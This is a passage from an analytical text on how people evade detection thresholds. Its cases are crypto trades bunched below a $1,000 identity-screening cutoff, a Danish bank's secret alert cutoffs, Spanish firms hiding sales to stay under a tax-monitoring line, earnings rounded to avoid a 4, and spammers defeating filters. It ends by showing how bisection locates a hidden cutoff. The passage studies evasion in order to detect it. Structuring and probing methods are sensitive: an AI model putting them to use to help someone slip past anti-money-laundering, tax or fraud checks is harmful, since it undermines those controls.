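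The placebo results are less clear. Ethereum-to-yen trades bunched below the placebo cutoffs but not below the real one. Bitcoin-to-dollar trades bunched below $500 on unregulated exchanges and on those that screened everyone. Nershi plausibly attributes the $500 results to the larger number of small trades on these exchanges, but leaves a full explanation of trading on unregulated exchanges to others. The curve can evidently produce an apparent excess where no cutoff exists.

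Trades of exactly $1,000 are less of a problem. They trigger screening, so they fall outside the ten excluded bins and pull the curve upward. That makes the excess below the cutoff look smaller than it is.

### The size of the excess

Nershi's most striking example is Coinmetro, an Estonian exchange where b was 58.8 for trades from Bitcoin to euros, with a standard error of 8.36. She interprets this as nearly 59 times more trades below the cutoff than predicted. Her formula gives a much smaller figure, because b is the excess across the whole range divided by the number of trades in an average bin, and the range contains ten bins.

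Suppose the curve predicts 100 trades in each of the ten bins, or 1,000 in all, and the exchange records 1,250. The excess of 250 trades is 2.5 times the average predicted per bin, so b is 2.5. But the range as a whole has only 25% more trades than predicted, which is b divided by ten.

For Coinmetro, the excess is therefore still large, at about 5.9 times the predicted number, and the total is 6.9 times the prediction. The correction matters more for the estimates pooled across exchanges, which Nershi describes as between two and eight times more trades than expected.

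| Trades | b | Extra trades, compared with prediction | Share of trades in the range that are extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coinmetro, Bitcoin to euros | 58.8 | 588% | 85% |
| All threshold-screening exchanges, Bitcoin to yen | About 8 | 80% | 44% |
| Other combinations with significant bunching | 2 to 3 | 20–30% | 17–23% |

For most combinations, then, roughly four out of five trades between 900 and 1,000 would have fallen in that range even without a screening rule. An exchange that treated every such trade as attempted evasion would usually be wrong.

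Even the corrected sizes depend heavily on the data and method. In the 2020 draft, which used 34 days of trades and a somewhat different calculation, Nershi estimated an excess of about 18 for trades from Ethereum to yen and called it highly significant. The published study shows no significant bunching below the cutoff for this pair. The evidence that people respond to the cutoff is therefore stronger than the evidence for any estimate of how many do.

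### Who stays below the line

Bunching does not show that any particular trade was criminal, as Nershi acknowledges. Her records contain the time, quantity and price of each trade but nothing about the customer, so she cannot tell whether ten trades of $950 came from ten people or from one person splitting $9,500.

Nershi argues that most honest customers would have little reason to split their trades. Screening is free, requires only basic documents and personal information, and happens once, after which the customer can trade any amount. In the draft, she compares it to the pre-screening that lets American air passengers through security faster. Someone who keeps splitting trades to avoid screening may well have something to hide.

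Another possible reason, according to the draft, is privacy, since a customer may not want to send identity documents to a young company in another country. In terms of the earlier model, the evasion cost is also low. A person with $4,500 of Bitcoin to sell needs five trades instead of one and can make them from home, so a mild dislike of paperwork could be enough reason to split the sale.

Besides screening large trades, exchanges had to identify and respond to risks in their own business. Nershi also argues that they failed to do this, because they should have noticed the bunching below 1,000 and screened more of those customers, yet the bunching persisted. However, her data cover only about two months around the deadline for the new rules, and the guidance she quotes on structured transactions dates from 2021. Exchanges may also have investigated some of these customers without stopping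 the trades. Whatever they did, the bunching shows that customers still had an incentive to stay below 1,000.

### Before and after in the British Virgin Islands

On July 10, 2020, nine days after Nershi's data begin, the British Virgin Islands told its exchanges to screen customers who traded $1,000 or more. This let her compare the same exchanges before and after the cutoff.

Trading could have changed that month for other reasons, such as price changes. She therefore subtracts the change on unregulated exchanges from the change in the British Virgin Islands, a method called difference-in-differences. The outcome is each bin's share of the day's trades between $750 and $1,250. That range has 50 bins, so each would hold 2% if trades were spread evenly.

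The share of Bitcoin trades in the last $10 below the cutoff rose by 7.6 percentage points compared with the unregulated exchanges. For Ethereum the rise was 3.4 points. Over the last $50, the rise averaged 1.8 points per bin for Bitcoin and 1.1 for Ethereum, or about 9 and 5.5 points across the five $10 bins. Most of the additional Bitcoin trades were therefore within $10 of the cutoff, as one would expect if people knew exactly where it was and wanted to make as few trades as possible. Nershi found no significant change below $500 or $1,500.

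The timing fits a response to the rule, but the comparison uses only two exchanges and little more than a week of earlier trading. That period is too short to establish that the two exchanges had been following the same trend as the unregulated ones. The guidance also set no date for starting to screen, so Nershi doesn't know when customers first faced the cutoff.

Another difficulty is that, in a separate estimate, Bitcoin trades in the British Virgin Islands already bunched below $1,000 before July 10, at least as much as afterwards. Nershi suggests that customers may have anticipated the rule. Sales of exactly 0.1 Bitcoin could also cause bunching there whenever the price is between $9,000 and $10,000. The Ethereum result is cleaner, since there was no significant bunching beforehand and about 25% more trades than predicted afterwards, once b is divided by ten. Nershi treats the before-and-after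 comparison as supporting evidence, not proof.

### A search for leaks at a Danish bank

Researchers can't say much about a secret cutoff without giving it away. Jensen and colleagues examined two kinds of transaction at Spar Nord in 2019 and call them only type A and type B. These types could be cash deposits, wire transfers or card purchases, for example. There were about 50,000 transactions of type A and 250,000 of type B, and each type had its own cutoff.

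To find out whether criminals had learned the cutoffs, the researchers measured both the excess below each cutoff and the shortfall above it, whereas Nershi counts only the excess.

They first convert each transaction t into its distance from the cutoff T on a logarithmic scale:

z(t) = ln(t) − ln(T)

The cutoff is now at zero, and equal distances represent equal percentage differences rather than equal amounts of money. Financial data often look like a bell curve on this scale, which makes it easier to fit a smooth curve. The researchers discard the smallest and largest 0.1% of transactions and sort the rest into bins, using a standard formula to choose the number of bins. They then fit a polynomial to the bins, leaving out one bin below the cutoff and one to three bins above it.

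With nᵢ as the observed share of all transactions in bin i and n̂ᵢ as the share the polynomial predicts, their measure of splitting is

ζ = sum of (nᵢ − n̂ᵢ) over the bin below + sum of (n̂ᵢ − nᵢ) over the excluded bins above

Both parts are positive if people split large transactions into small ones. The researchers bootstrap ζ by drawing 10,000 new samples from the transactions and recalculating ζ for each. Their lower limit is the value that 95% of the results exceed, and they count ζ as evidence of splitting only if this limit is above zero.

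To see how much splitting the method can detect, they generated artificial transactions with roughly the same average, spread and number as the real ones. They then replaced each of a small number of transactions above the cutoff with one or more smaller ones below it, leaving out any remainder. The table gives ζ in percent, with the lower limit in brackets.

| Data | Bins left out above the cutoff | Type A | Type B |
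|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, none split | 1 | −0.06 (−0.32) | −0.02 (−0.17) |
| | 2 | −0.46 (−0.85) | −0.02 (−0.23) |
| | 3 | – | −0.05 (−0.48) |
| Simulated, 0.1% split | 1 | 0.19 (−0.06) | 0.26 (0.12) |
| | 2 | −0.15 (−0.57) | 0.30 (0.10) |
| | 3 | – | 0.27 (−0.10) |
| Simulated, 0.5% split | 1 | 1.20 (0.90) | 1.25 (1.08) |
| | 2 | 1.05 (0.61) | 1.50 (1.29) |
| | 3 | – | 1.88 (1.47) |
| Real transactions, 2019 | 1 | −0.97 (−1.25) | 0.12 (−0.01) |
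| | 2 | −3.22 (−3.61) | −0.27 (−0.45) |
| | 3 | – | −0.46 (−0.83) |

The method detected splitting every time when 0.5% of transactions were split. When 0.1% were split, it missed the splitting in the smaller sample and found it in two of three attempts in the larger one. It found no evidence of splitting in the real data.

### How much splitting the test could miss

In the larger sample, 0.1% is 250 transactions a year. A gang that split fewer than that could easily have escaped notice. One of the real type B estimates also came very close to counting as evidence, with a lower limit of −0.01. Round numbers might explain this, because Jensen and colleagues put a payment of exactly the cutoff in the bin below it, even though such a payment can trigger an alert.

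The type A results are harder to interpret. A negative ζ means that fewer transactions fell below the cutoff, or more fell above it, than the curve predicted. Splitting would have the opposite effect, but −3.22% is a large error in either direction. In the simulation with two bins left out above the cutoff, splitting 0.5% of transactions raised ζ by only about 1.5 points. If the curve fits the real data this badly, the same amount of splitting could be present and ζ would still be well below zero. The simulations probably make the method look more sensitive to type A splitting than it is.

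The bins are also wide. With the figures given for the simulations, the single bin below the cutoff starts at about half the cutoff. For a $10,000 cutoff, it would hold every payment from roughly $5,000 to $10,000, so a narrow cluster at $9,900 would be mixed with thousands of ordinary payments. Nershi's ten bins together cover only the last tenth of the range below her cutoff.

The bank withdrew the type A cutoff sometime in 2020 or 2021, which gave Jensen and colleagues another way to test for evasion. If launderers had been staying below the cutoff, they could now make larger transactions, and the distribution should change. The researchers compared the last month before the withdrawal with the same period a year later, using a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The p-value was 0.26, so chance alone would produce a gap at least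 this large about a quarter of the time. Two months of data also showed no significant difference. Longer periods did, which the researchers attribute to Denmark's Covid lockdown.

This adds little to the case against a leak. At the 2019 rate, there are about 4,200 type A transactions a month. With two samples of that size, a gap has to be about three percentage points to be significant at the 5% level, and splitting 0.5% of transactions would create a gap of only about half a point. Launderers who had learned the cutoff might also have stayed below it because nobody told them it had been removed.

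### What secrecy may have contributed

People clustered below the published cutoff, but there was no detectable clustering below the secret ones. We would expect this if secrecy works, although the difference between the results may be smaller than it looks.

Suppose the Danish transactions had the same 20–30% excess in the last tenth below the cutoff as most of the cryptocurrency trades. In the simulated data, that tenth holds about 0.9% of type A transactions and 1.2% of type B, so the excess would be 0.2–0.3% of all type A transactions and 0.2–0.4% of type B. Splitting 0.1% of transactions in the simulations added about 0.2% below the cutoff, which the method missed in type A and usually detected in type B. So in type A, the smaller sample, the method could well have missed a response of the size Nershi found, but in type B it would probably have detected one. It should have detected an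 80% excess, like the one in Bitcoin-to-yen trades, at least in type B.

Even a clear difference could have causes other than secrecy.

| | Cryptocurrency exchanges | Danish bank |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff | Published, 1,000 dollars or euros | Confidential, different for each type |
| Consequence of crossing it | Identity screening for customers not yet screened | Possible alert and review by staff |
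| Customers | Traders on exchanges in several countries | Clients of one bank |
| Period | Summer 2020 | 2019 |
| Known to the bank or exchange before the transaction | Often little about unscreened customers | Identity and account history |

A criminal with a bank account has already given the bank a name, so staying below the cutoff cannot keep him anonymous. He also has less to gain from it because Spar Nord does not flag every transaction above its cutoffs, and it uses other rules and models that can flag transactions below them. A launderer who knew the exact cutoffs would still not know which payments were safe. The absence of bunching might therefore be due as much to these additional checks as to secrecy.

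Launderers may also make little effort to evade detection. *Cleaning mafia cash* (Nazzari and Riccardi, 2024) reports that the few existing empirical studies found laundering methods were often less sophisticated than politicians and the media suggest. Launderers who deposit cash without thinking about alerts don't create a cluster of deposits below a cutoff, whether the cutoff is public or confidential.

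The result also does not rule out a leak. Jensen and colleagues say that it raises confidence in the bank's controls but cannot prove that they work. A bank employee who sells the cutoff to a single gang has good reason not to tell anyone else. The gang could use it for a few dozen transactions a year, far too few to show up among 250,000. Bunching estimation is better suited to detecting a leak that has spread widely.

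Comparing a public and a secret cutoff among the same customers would be a fairer test. American banks could do this because they use both kinds. If their customers bunched under $10,000 but not under the bank's own cutoff, differences between countries or products could not explain it. A report and an alert would still have different consequences, but a bank could reduce this problem by comparing customers before and after it moved its secret cutoff. It would need enough transactions to detect a small response, and it would have to keep the new cutoff from its own staff as far as possible.

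## Company accounts: a tax-monitoring line in Spain and the rounding of earnings

Unlike banks, which count their customers' cash themselves, tax offices and investors rely largely on figures that companies calculate. A company near a cutoff can therefore reach the favourable side by changing either its business or its accounts.

### The €6 million line in Spain

In 1995 the Spanish tax authority set up a Large Taxpayers Unit to monitor companies with annual revenue above 1 billion pesetas (€6.01 million). Companies just above and just below this line face the same tax rates and file the same paperwork. The authority's computers compare every tax return with other records, such as what a company's customers say they bought from it, and auditors follow up the discrepancies. The unit has more auditors per company than the rest of the authority, and they are more experienced on average, so a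 discrepancy is more likely to be investigated if the company is above the line.

Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2018), in *Under the Radar*, studied how companies responded. Their 2015 working paper, which reaches the same main conclusions, uses financial statements that companies had to file from 1995 to 2007. The data cover about 80% of Spanish companies with revenue between €3 million and €9 million and contain 285,570 yearly observations.

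Reported revenue bunched below the line in every year. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez estimated the excess by fitting a smooth curve, much as Nershi did for cryptocurrency trades, but also required it to match the shortfall above the line. The shortfall ends at about €6.53 million.

The number of extra companies below the line equals the number that the curve predicts in the first €94,000 above it. The evasion band would be only that wide if every company near the line had responded, but the estimates imply that about two thirds of the companies expected just above the line stayed there, although they could have escaped the unit by reporting slightly less. Allowing for these companies, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez put the average reduction among those that moved at between €276,000 and €520,000. The higher figure is the distance from the line to the end of the shortfall, and therefore the width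 of the band for the companies with the most to gain.

There are about 30% more companies between €5.7 million and the line than the curve predicts, which is close to the 20–30% excess in most of the cryptocurrency trades. So roughly three out of four companies in that range would have been there without the unit.

About 250 companies a year bunched below the line, few compared with the number above it. The unit monitored 11,107 companies in 1995 and 34,923 in 2007, mainly because prices rose and the economy grew while the line stayed the same. Its staff hardly grew, so each company probably received less attention over time.

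Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez found no bunching at a different cutoff, the revenue limit below which companies paid a corporate tax rate five percentage points lower. That limit rose from €1.5 million to €8 million over the period. A lower rate is presumably worth less to a company that already hides much of its profit, while closer monitoring could expose everything it hides.

### Hidden sales or smaller companies

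A company can stay below the line by turning customers away or by leaving sales out of its accounts. Revenue figures look the same in both cases, so Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez compared companies' spending on materials and wages with their revenue.

A company with €6.4 million in sales might spend 75% of that on materials and 10% on wages. If it hides €400,000 of sales but reports its costs honestly, materials rise to 80% of reported revenue and wages to 10.7%. If it also pays €100,000 of its wages in undeclared cash, the reported wage share falls to 9%. The company also has an incentive to overstate its materials, because that lowers its corporate tax and value added tax (VAT).

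In the model, a company that really shrinks, stopping at €6 million when it could sell €6.4 million, is more productive than other companies with similar sales and needs less of both inputs for each euro of sales. The three possibilities therefore predict different changes in inputs per euro of sales between companies just below the line and those just above it.

| | Materials as a share of revenue | Wages as a share of revenue |
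|---|---|---|
| Companies shrank | Rises | Rises |
| Companies hid sales only | Falls | Falls |
| Companies hid sales and misreported both costs | Falls | Rises |
| Observed | Falls from almost 80% to 78% | Rises from 10% to 11% |

The observed pattern fits the third possibility and rules out shrinking as the whole explanation, though some companies may still have held back sales. An earlier draft reports that revenue growth slows as companies approach the line from below, which could happen whether or not they held back sales.

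Another explanation is that companies with many workers find it harder to hide sales, because more people would have to keep quiet. The companies left above the line would then have higher wage bills even if nobody misreported wages. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez reject this because companies in sectors with larger workforces don't bunch less. However, they compare only 16 sectors, and the typical workforce in a sector is weak evidence of which companies within it moved below the line.

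The evidence from companies further from the line is more convincing. Companies below the line declare taxable profits of about 5% of revenue, compared with 6% above it, and the gap persists well outside the range where companies bunch. Value added, which is roughly the amount subject to VAT, is 19% of revenue below the line and 22% above it. Companies that adjusted their reported revenue to avoid the unit can't explain differences that far from the line, so the most likely reason is that companies cheat less when they are monitored more closely.

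The Spanish tax agency has also documented companies that transferred part of their activity to a new legal entity, whose revenue was then compared with the line separately. This is similar to dividing $45,000 into five deposits, although setting up a second company costs more than making another deposit.

### Why a paper trail strengthens the response

Companies that sell to other businesses are easier to check than those that sell to the public, such as restaurants, whose customers rarely keep the receipt. A business customer records its purchases because it can claim them against its own taxes, and Spanish companies must declare their dealings with each supplier and client. If a metalworks reports €5.9 million of sales but its customers report buying €6.3 million from it, the tax agency's computers can detect the difference.

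Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez tested whether this affects bunching by estimating the average response separately for each sector.

| Sectors | Share of sales to final consumers | Average reduction in reported revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised construction, transport, metal and equipment manufacturing | Under 10% | €110,000–150,000 |
| Retail, restaurants and hotels | Over 80% | €60,000–70,000 |

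Across all 16 sectors, an extra ten percentage points in the share of sales made to consumers was associated with a response about €5,200 smaller. The relationship held after allowing for the number of employees and the amount of equipment and buildings companies owned. Sales to consumers explain only about a third of the variation in response between sectors, so other differences matter too.

The discrepancy in the metalworks' records exists whether the company is above or below the line, but the Large Taxpayers Unit is more likely to act on it. The metalworks therefore gains more than a restaurant does by staying below the line. A restaurant has few records to compare, so extra auditors make less difference to it and it has less reason to avoid them.

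Bunching is therefore a poor guide to how much tax a sector evades. Restaurants might hide more of their sales than metalworks do and still bunch less, because even a good auditor would struggle to find the missing cash.

### Extending the closer monitoring

Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez conclude that Spain would benefit from monitoring smaller companies as closely as large ones. In their analysis, the gain to society is what companies would save by evading less, such as the cost of keeping a second set of books or the sales they lose by refusing cards. They exclude the extra tax because it only moves money from companies to the government.

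These costs are hard to observe, so the researchers infer them from the companies that stay just above the line. Such a company declares about €60,000 more profit than it would just below the line and pays about €19,500 more tax. It could avoid the extra tax by reporting slightly less revenue, so evasion presumably costs it at least that much. From this the researchers estimate that monitoring one more company saves €3,300 in evasion costs, or as much as €57,000 if they include VAT and payroll tax.

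Monitoring is cheap by comparison. The unit had about 125 highly qualified auditors for some 30,000 companies. Each auditor earned €60,000 to €80,000 a year, so their salaries came to between €250 and €333 per company annually.

Even the lowest estimate of the benefit is about ten times the cost. But the cost includes only the auditors' pay, not the time honest companies spend answering their questions. The estimated benefit also depends on why companies stay above the line. Some may not know about the line, in which case their behaviour is not evidence of the cost of evasion, and Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez acknowledge that this would make their estimates too high.

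The calculation also concerns only one additional company. If Spain lowered the line to €4 million, companies could bunch below the new line instead. The evidence for closer monitoring is therefore better than the evidence for any particular line.

### The dispute over missing small losses

Companies also care about thresholds that no authority has set, such as the one between a loss and a profit. Investors and lenders may treat a company that barely made a profit quite differently from one that barely made a loss, so managers have a reason to turn a small loss into a small profit.

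In *Earnings Management to Avoid Earnings Decreases and Losses*, Burgstahler and Dichev (1997) found fewer small losses and more small profits than a smooth distribution would contain. They estimated that 30% to 44% of companies that would have reported a small loss adjusted their accounts to show a profit. Many researchers have since treated a shortage of earnings just below zero as a sign of manipulation.

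Durtschi and Easton (2005) replied in *Earnings Management?* that the method could have produced much of the gap. Burgstahler and Dichev had divided each company's profit by its market value to compare companies of different sizes. Investors usually pay less for a company that makes a loss, so the division affects losses and profits differently.

Suppose one company earns $1 million and another loses $1 million, and investors value the first at $100 million and the second at $40 million. Dividing earnings by market value gives +1% and −2.5%, which puts the loss further from zero than the profit. If this happens to many companies, small losses move away from zero and leave a gap, even though nobody has altered any accounts. Durtschi and Easton found no similar gap in earnings per share when they left out the division. They also argued that requiring a market value at the start of the year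 removed more companies with small losses from the sample than companies with small profits.

Their reply leaves open whether managers alter small losses, but it shows that a gap in reported earnings is only as informative as our estimate of what the distribution would be without manipulation. Rounded figures offer a way around this problem because we can calculate roughly how often each digit should appear.

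### The gain from a tenth of a cent

Earnings per share are a company's profit divided by its number of shares. U.S. companies report them to the nearest cent. AlixPartners' *Four is the loneliest number* gives the example of 22.4 cents rounding down to 22 and 22.5 cents rounding up to 23.

If a company has 100 million shares, a tenth of a cent per share is $100,000. With earnings of 22.4 cents a share, it can reach 22.5 cents and report 23 by finding another $100,000 of profit, while at 22.1 cents it would need $400,000. Either way, the reported figure rises by a full cent, as if profit had risen by $1 million.

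A manager willing to stretch the accounts by $250,000 would therefore round up from 22.4 or 22.3, but not from 22.2. These figures form an evasion band just below the cutoff of 22.5. A 4 in the first decimal place needs the smallest increase to reach the cutoff, so 4s should disappear first.

The rounding rule sets a cutoff but is not itself a detection rule, because nobody flags a company for reporting 22 cents instead of 23. Researchers use the cutoff to test for manipulation. They check how often a 4 appears in the first decimal place of a company's unrounded earnings per share, in cents, and treat a long absence as suspicious.

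*Quadrophobia* (Grundfest and Malenko, 2009) was the first paper to describe the test. Companies report earnings per share only in whole cents, so the researchers had to recalculate the missing digit from raw profits and share counts (Advisor Perspectives, *Quadrophobia*, 2010). A later version covered 951,612 quarterly reports from 25,189 companies between 1980 and 2013, according to the insurance broker Woodruff Sawyer. The final version is *Quadrophobia* (Malenko, Grundfest and Shen, 2022).

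### How often the 4 is missing

If nobody adjusted the accounts, each digit should appear about 10% of the time. According to the online appendix to the final version, a 4 appears in about 8.6% of profitable quarters, excluding the last quarter of each financial year, so about one in seven of the expected 4s is missing. The share is roughly one percentage point lower when analysts publish forecasts of the company's earnings, and Malenko and colleagues report that 4s are especially rare when an extra cent would let the company meet those forecasts.

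Losses provide a check because the incentive to round is reversed. A loss of 22.5 cents rounds to 23, while a loss of 22.4 rounds to 22, so a manager would want to turn the 5 into a 4. The appendix gives these frequencies for quarters with losses.

| First decimal digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of quarters (%) | 10.0 | 11.1 | 10.6 | 10.4 | 10.3 | 9.6 | 9.6 | 9.4 | 9.4 | 9.6 |

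The digits from 1 to 4 are more common than expected and 5 to 9 are less common, as Malenko and colleagues predicted. But rounding can't fully explain the pattern, because managers who lower their losses just enough to round down should mostly produce 4s, and the most common digit is 1. The drop of about 0.7 percentage points from 4 to 5 is better evidence, because it is far larger than the changes from 3 to 4 or from 5 to 6.

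The appendix also covers how companies round up. One way is to change short-term estimates in the accounts, such as the amount customers owe but will never pay. Companies that relied more on these estimates reported fewer 4s. Another way is to change the business itself, for example by cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward, but the researchers found no link between this and missing 4s. They point out that managers have little time between first calculating earnings and announcing them. That is long enough to revise an estimate, but by then it is too late to cut the last quarter's research.

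Adjusting an estimate isn't necessarily improper. Accounting rules leave room for judgement, and a manager may choose the more favourable of two defensible figures. Grundfest and Malenko make the same point, but say that a shortage of 4s may still be associated with a tendency towards worse practices.

### False alarms among honest companies

In the test, a company scores 1 if it has had no 4 in its last N profitable quarters and 0 if it has had at least one. The main version uses four quarters, and others use 10, 20 or 40. The choice of N matters a great deal because an honest company has a chance of 0.9 to the power N of avoiding the digit by luck.

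Over 40 profitable quarters that chance is about 1.5%, so about 74 of 5,000 honest companies would fail the test. Over four quarters the chance is 66%, so about 3,280 would fail.

As with the bank's alerts, precision depends on how many companies round up. Suppose that 500 of the 5,000 companies round up half of their 4s, which lowers their frequency of 4s from 10% to 5%, and that the other 4,500 round up none.

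| Profitable quarters checked | Honest companies flagged | Rounders flagged | Alert precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,952 | 407 | 12% |
| 10 | 1,569 | 299 | 16% |
| 20 | 547 | 179 | 25% |
| 40 | 67 | 64 | 49% |

A longer history makes an alert more reliable but misses more rounders. With 40 quarters, about half the flagged companies are honest, and the test misses 436 of the 500 rounders. It also needs at least ten years of earnings, so it can't cover young companies or those that often make losses.

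The real data suggest that flagged companies are a mixed group as well. Companies with no 4 in 40 quarters report a 4 in 7.0% of later quarters, compared with 8.7% for other companies. If they all suppressed 4s consistently, that rate should be close to zero. The habit persists measurably, but many of these companies evidently round up only sometimes or had no 4s by chance.

### Predicting trouble

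Malenko and colleagues report that missing 4s predict restatements (corrections to a company's past accounts), class action lawsuits by investors, and enforcement actions by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies. The appendix gives statistical coefficients, which we can convert into approximate probabilities that a violation or faulty accounting period begins within the next five years and later comes to light.

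| | At least one 4 in the last four profitable quarters | No 4 in the last four profitable quarters |
|---|---|---|
| SEC enforcement action | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| Restatement | 15.6% | 16.4% |
| Class action lawsuit | 2.5% | 2.8% |

The differences are too consistent to be chance, in a sample of more than 400,000 company quarters for each outcome, but they are small for any single company. Companies without a 4 are about a fifth more likely to face an enforcement action, and more than 98% of them will not face one. Looking back over ten quarters instead of four gives similar results.

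Accountants already have several formulas for predicting misconduct from items such as unpaid bills, inventory and sales growth. With a ten-quarter history, missing 4s still help to predict enforcement actions when the researchers include 28 measures from earlier studies. For restatements, the effect is no longer significant once they add inventory turnover, although this also reduces the sample.

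The SEC's use of the test to choose its targets is unlikely to explain much of why the test predicts enforcement. The enforcement sample runs from 1980 to 2011, and the first press reports of SEC enquiries about missing 4s date from 2018.

### Enforcement by the SEC

In June 2018, BloombergQuint's *Better to Round Up Than Down* described an SEC investigation into missing 4s. The SEC had asked at least ten companies about accounting adjustments that could have raised their earnings per share. It later set up an "EPS initiative" to search systematically for companies that made such adjustments.

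CFO Dive, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the SEC keeps a database of companies' quarterly reports going back about twelve years and looks for companies where a 4 appears less than 10% of the time. Taken literally, that test would be very loose. Honest companies with 48 quarterly reports would average 4.8 fours each, and nearly half would have four or fewer and so be flagged. With about 5,500 listed companies to watch, the SEC would need a stricter threshold or further evidence to get a list short enough to investigate.

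CFO Dive lists the initiative's first three cases.

| Company | What the SEC alleged | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Interface, a carpet manufacturer | Accounting adjustments without support, over several quarters | $5 million |
| Fulton Financial, a bank holding company | A valuation that didn't follow the method it had disclosed | $1.5 million |
| Healthcare Services Group | Failure to record likely losses from lawsuits | $6 million |

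All three companies settled without admitting or denying wrongdoing. The charges concern specific entries in their accounts, because a lack of 4s is not itself an offence. Like a bank's alert software, the digit test only helps investigators decide where to look.

Grundfest, a former SEC commissioner, told the Journal that the digit was a "remarkably powerful predictor of problematic accounting behavior", but the probabilities in the appendix support a weaker claim. Three settlements aren't enough to confirm his claim either, since we would also need to know how many companies the SEC investigated without finding anything.

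### Evading a known test

A company that knows about the digit test can easily defeat the strictest version, because a single 4 in 40 profitable quarters changes its score from 1 to 0. It could leave a 4 unchanged in a quarter when the extra cent doesn't matter, for example when it earns 22.4 cents and analysts expected 20, and still round up whenever a cent decides whether it meets the forecast.

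A test based on frequency is harder to evade, because the company has to leave more 4s in place. The appendix also tests scores based on the absence of both 3s and 4s, or of 2s, 3s and 4s. These predict later trouble too, but a company can evade them just as easily, since a single one of those digits is enough to avoid being flagged.

The test has been public since October 2009, and the press reports of 2018 gave companies a stronger reason to care about it. The final version of the study still calls the missing 4s pervasive and persistent, but its main estimates combine data from several decades, so they don't show whether the habit weakened after either date.

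If 4s were more common in the years after than in the years before, the test might have deterred companies from rounding up. Companies might also have kept rounding up when it mattered and left harmless 4s in place to evade the test. One way to tell would be to look only at quarters in which one cent decides whether a company meets its forecast. Deterrence should make 4s more common in those quarters, while evasion should make them more common mainly in other quarters.

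Regulators could also reduce the incentive to round up. Miller, Martin and Bahnson (2012), in *A Penny for Your Thoughts*, recommend a simple change to the reporting rule that they say would remove the temptation entirely. Publishing earnings to a tenth of a cent, for instance, would move the rounding cutoff one decimal place along, so crossing it would add only a tenth of a cent to the published figure instead of a whole cent. Investors would also see any 4 in the tenths place.

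### Filings written for machine readers

The wording of company reports provides clearer evidence of companies adapting to a published test. Many investors use software to read company filings, commonly by counting negative words. Finance researchers Loughran and McDonald published a word list for this purpose in 2011. General word lists had worked badly because they counted ordinary accounting terms such as "liability" as negative.

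Cao, Jiang, Yang and Zhang (2020), in *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, used the SEC's download records to estimate how many of each company's readers were machines. After 2011, companies with many machine readers cut back on words from the new list, relative to words that only an older general list counted as negative. Other companies changed less.

Companies with many machine readers differ from others in many ways, so several things could explain the difference between the two groups. The timing and the choice of words make the researchers' explanation more plausible. If these companies had simply had better news after 2011, they should have used fewer negative words of both kinds.

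Evading a word list takes almost no effort. A manager can replace a listed word with an unlisted synonym in seconds without changing the underlying news, whereas leaving out a sale causes a Spanish company at least some trouble with its books. There is also no fixed line to stay below. Each negative word a company removes can improve its score a little, so even companies far from any cutoff have a reason to edit, and their changes wouldn't show up as bunching at a particular value.

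## Filters whose cutoff can be found by probing

The managers who edited their company reports could look up the word list they were trying to evade. A spammer usually can't see which words a filter counts against a message, or how high the total can go before the filter blocks it. But he can send test messages to his own account and see which ones arrive. Since 2004, researchers have studied how much a spammer can learn about a filter from these yes-or-no results.

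### How a linear filter scores a message

A linear filter gives each word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a message, and blocks the message if the total is above a cutoff T:

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > T

Here wᵢ is the weight of word i, and xᵢ is 1 if the message contains the word and 0 if it doesn't. A naive Bayes filter, the most popular kind in the mid-2000s, learns its weights by counting. A word's weight is roughly the logarithm of how much more often the word appears in spam than in legitimate mail, as in this invented example.

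| Word | Share of spam containing it | Share of legitimate mail containing it | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| pills | 4% | 0.1% | +3.7 |
| free | 20% | 2% | +2.3 |
| meeting | 1% | 8% | −2.1 |

With a cutoff of 4, the filter blocks a message containing "free" and "pills" because the message scores 6.0. If the spammer adds "meeting", the score drops to 3.9 and the message gets through with its sales pitch unchanged.

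### Spam filtering as a game

In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues modelled the filter and the spammer as players in a game. The spammer gains 20 points for each spam message that gets through and loses one point for each word he adds, so he is willing to add up to 20 words. The filter loses one point for each spam message it misses and, in the mildest version of the game, ten for each legitimate message it blocks.

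The researchers tested the model on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. The spammer added words in one version and replaced words with synonyms in another.

| Filter | What the spammer does | Spam missed, out of 481 | Legitimate mail blocked, out of 2,412 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Nothing | 94 | 2 |
| Ordinary | Adds words | 481 | 2 |
| Adjusted | Adds words | 93 | 0 |
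| Ordinary | Uses synonyms | 408 | 2 |
| Adjusted | Uses synonyms | 164 | 1 |

For each message, the adjusted filter estimates which spam messages a clever spammer would have turned into this one, and counts their probability as evidence that the message is spam. It also blocks less legitimate mail, because a spammer would have disguised blatant spam, so an undisguised message that looks like spam is more likely to be legitimate.

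These results favour the filter, because the spammer knows every weight in the ordinary filter but doesn't suspect that anyone has adjusted it. Dalvi and colleagues also let both sides keep adapting. Once spammers overused the most innocent-looking words, the filter stopped treating those words as innocent. The spammers then dropped them, which made the words look innocent again, and the cycle repeated without reaching a stable point. The adjusted filter still did much better than the ordinary one in every round.

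### Finding a single hidden cutoff

In practice a spammer doesn't know the weights. The simplest case of this problem has only one unknown number. Suppose a rule flags every amount above a hidden cutoff somewhere between 0 and 10,000, and an evader wants to locate it to within 10. She can use bisection, the repeated halving described earlier. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, give the number of tries as

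n = log₂(G/η), rounded up,

where G is the width of the initial range and η is the precision she wants. Here log₂(10,000/10) is 9.97, so she needs 10 tries, which leave a range 9.8 wide. No other method has a better worst case. Working upwards in steps of 10 could take 999 tries. A rule-maker gains little by making the cutoff harder to guess, since a range of 1,000,000 would require only seven more tries.

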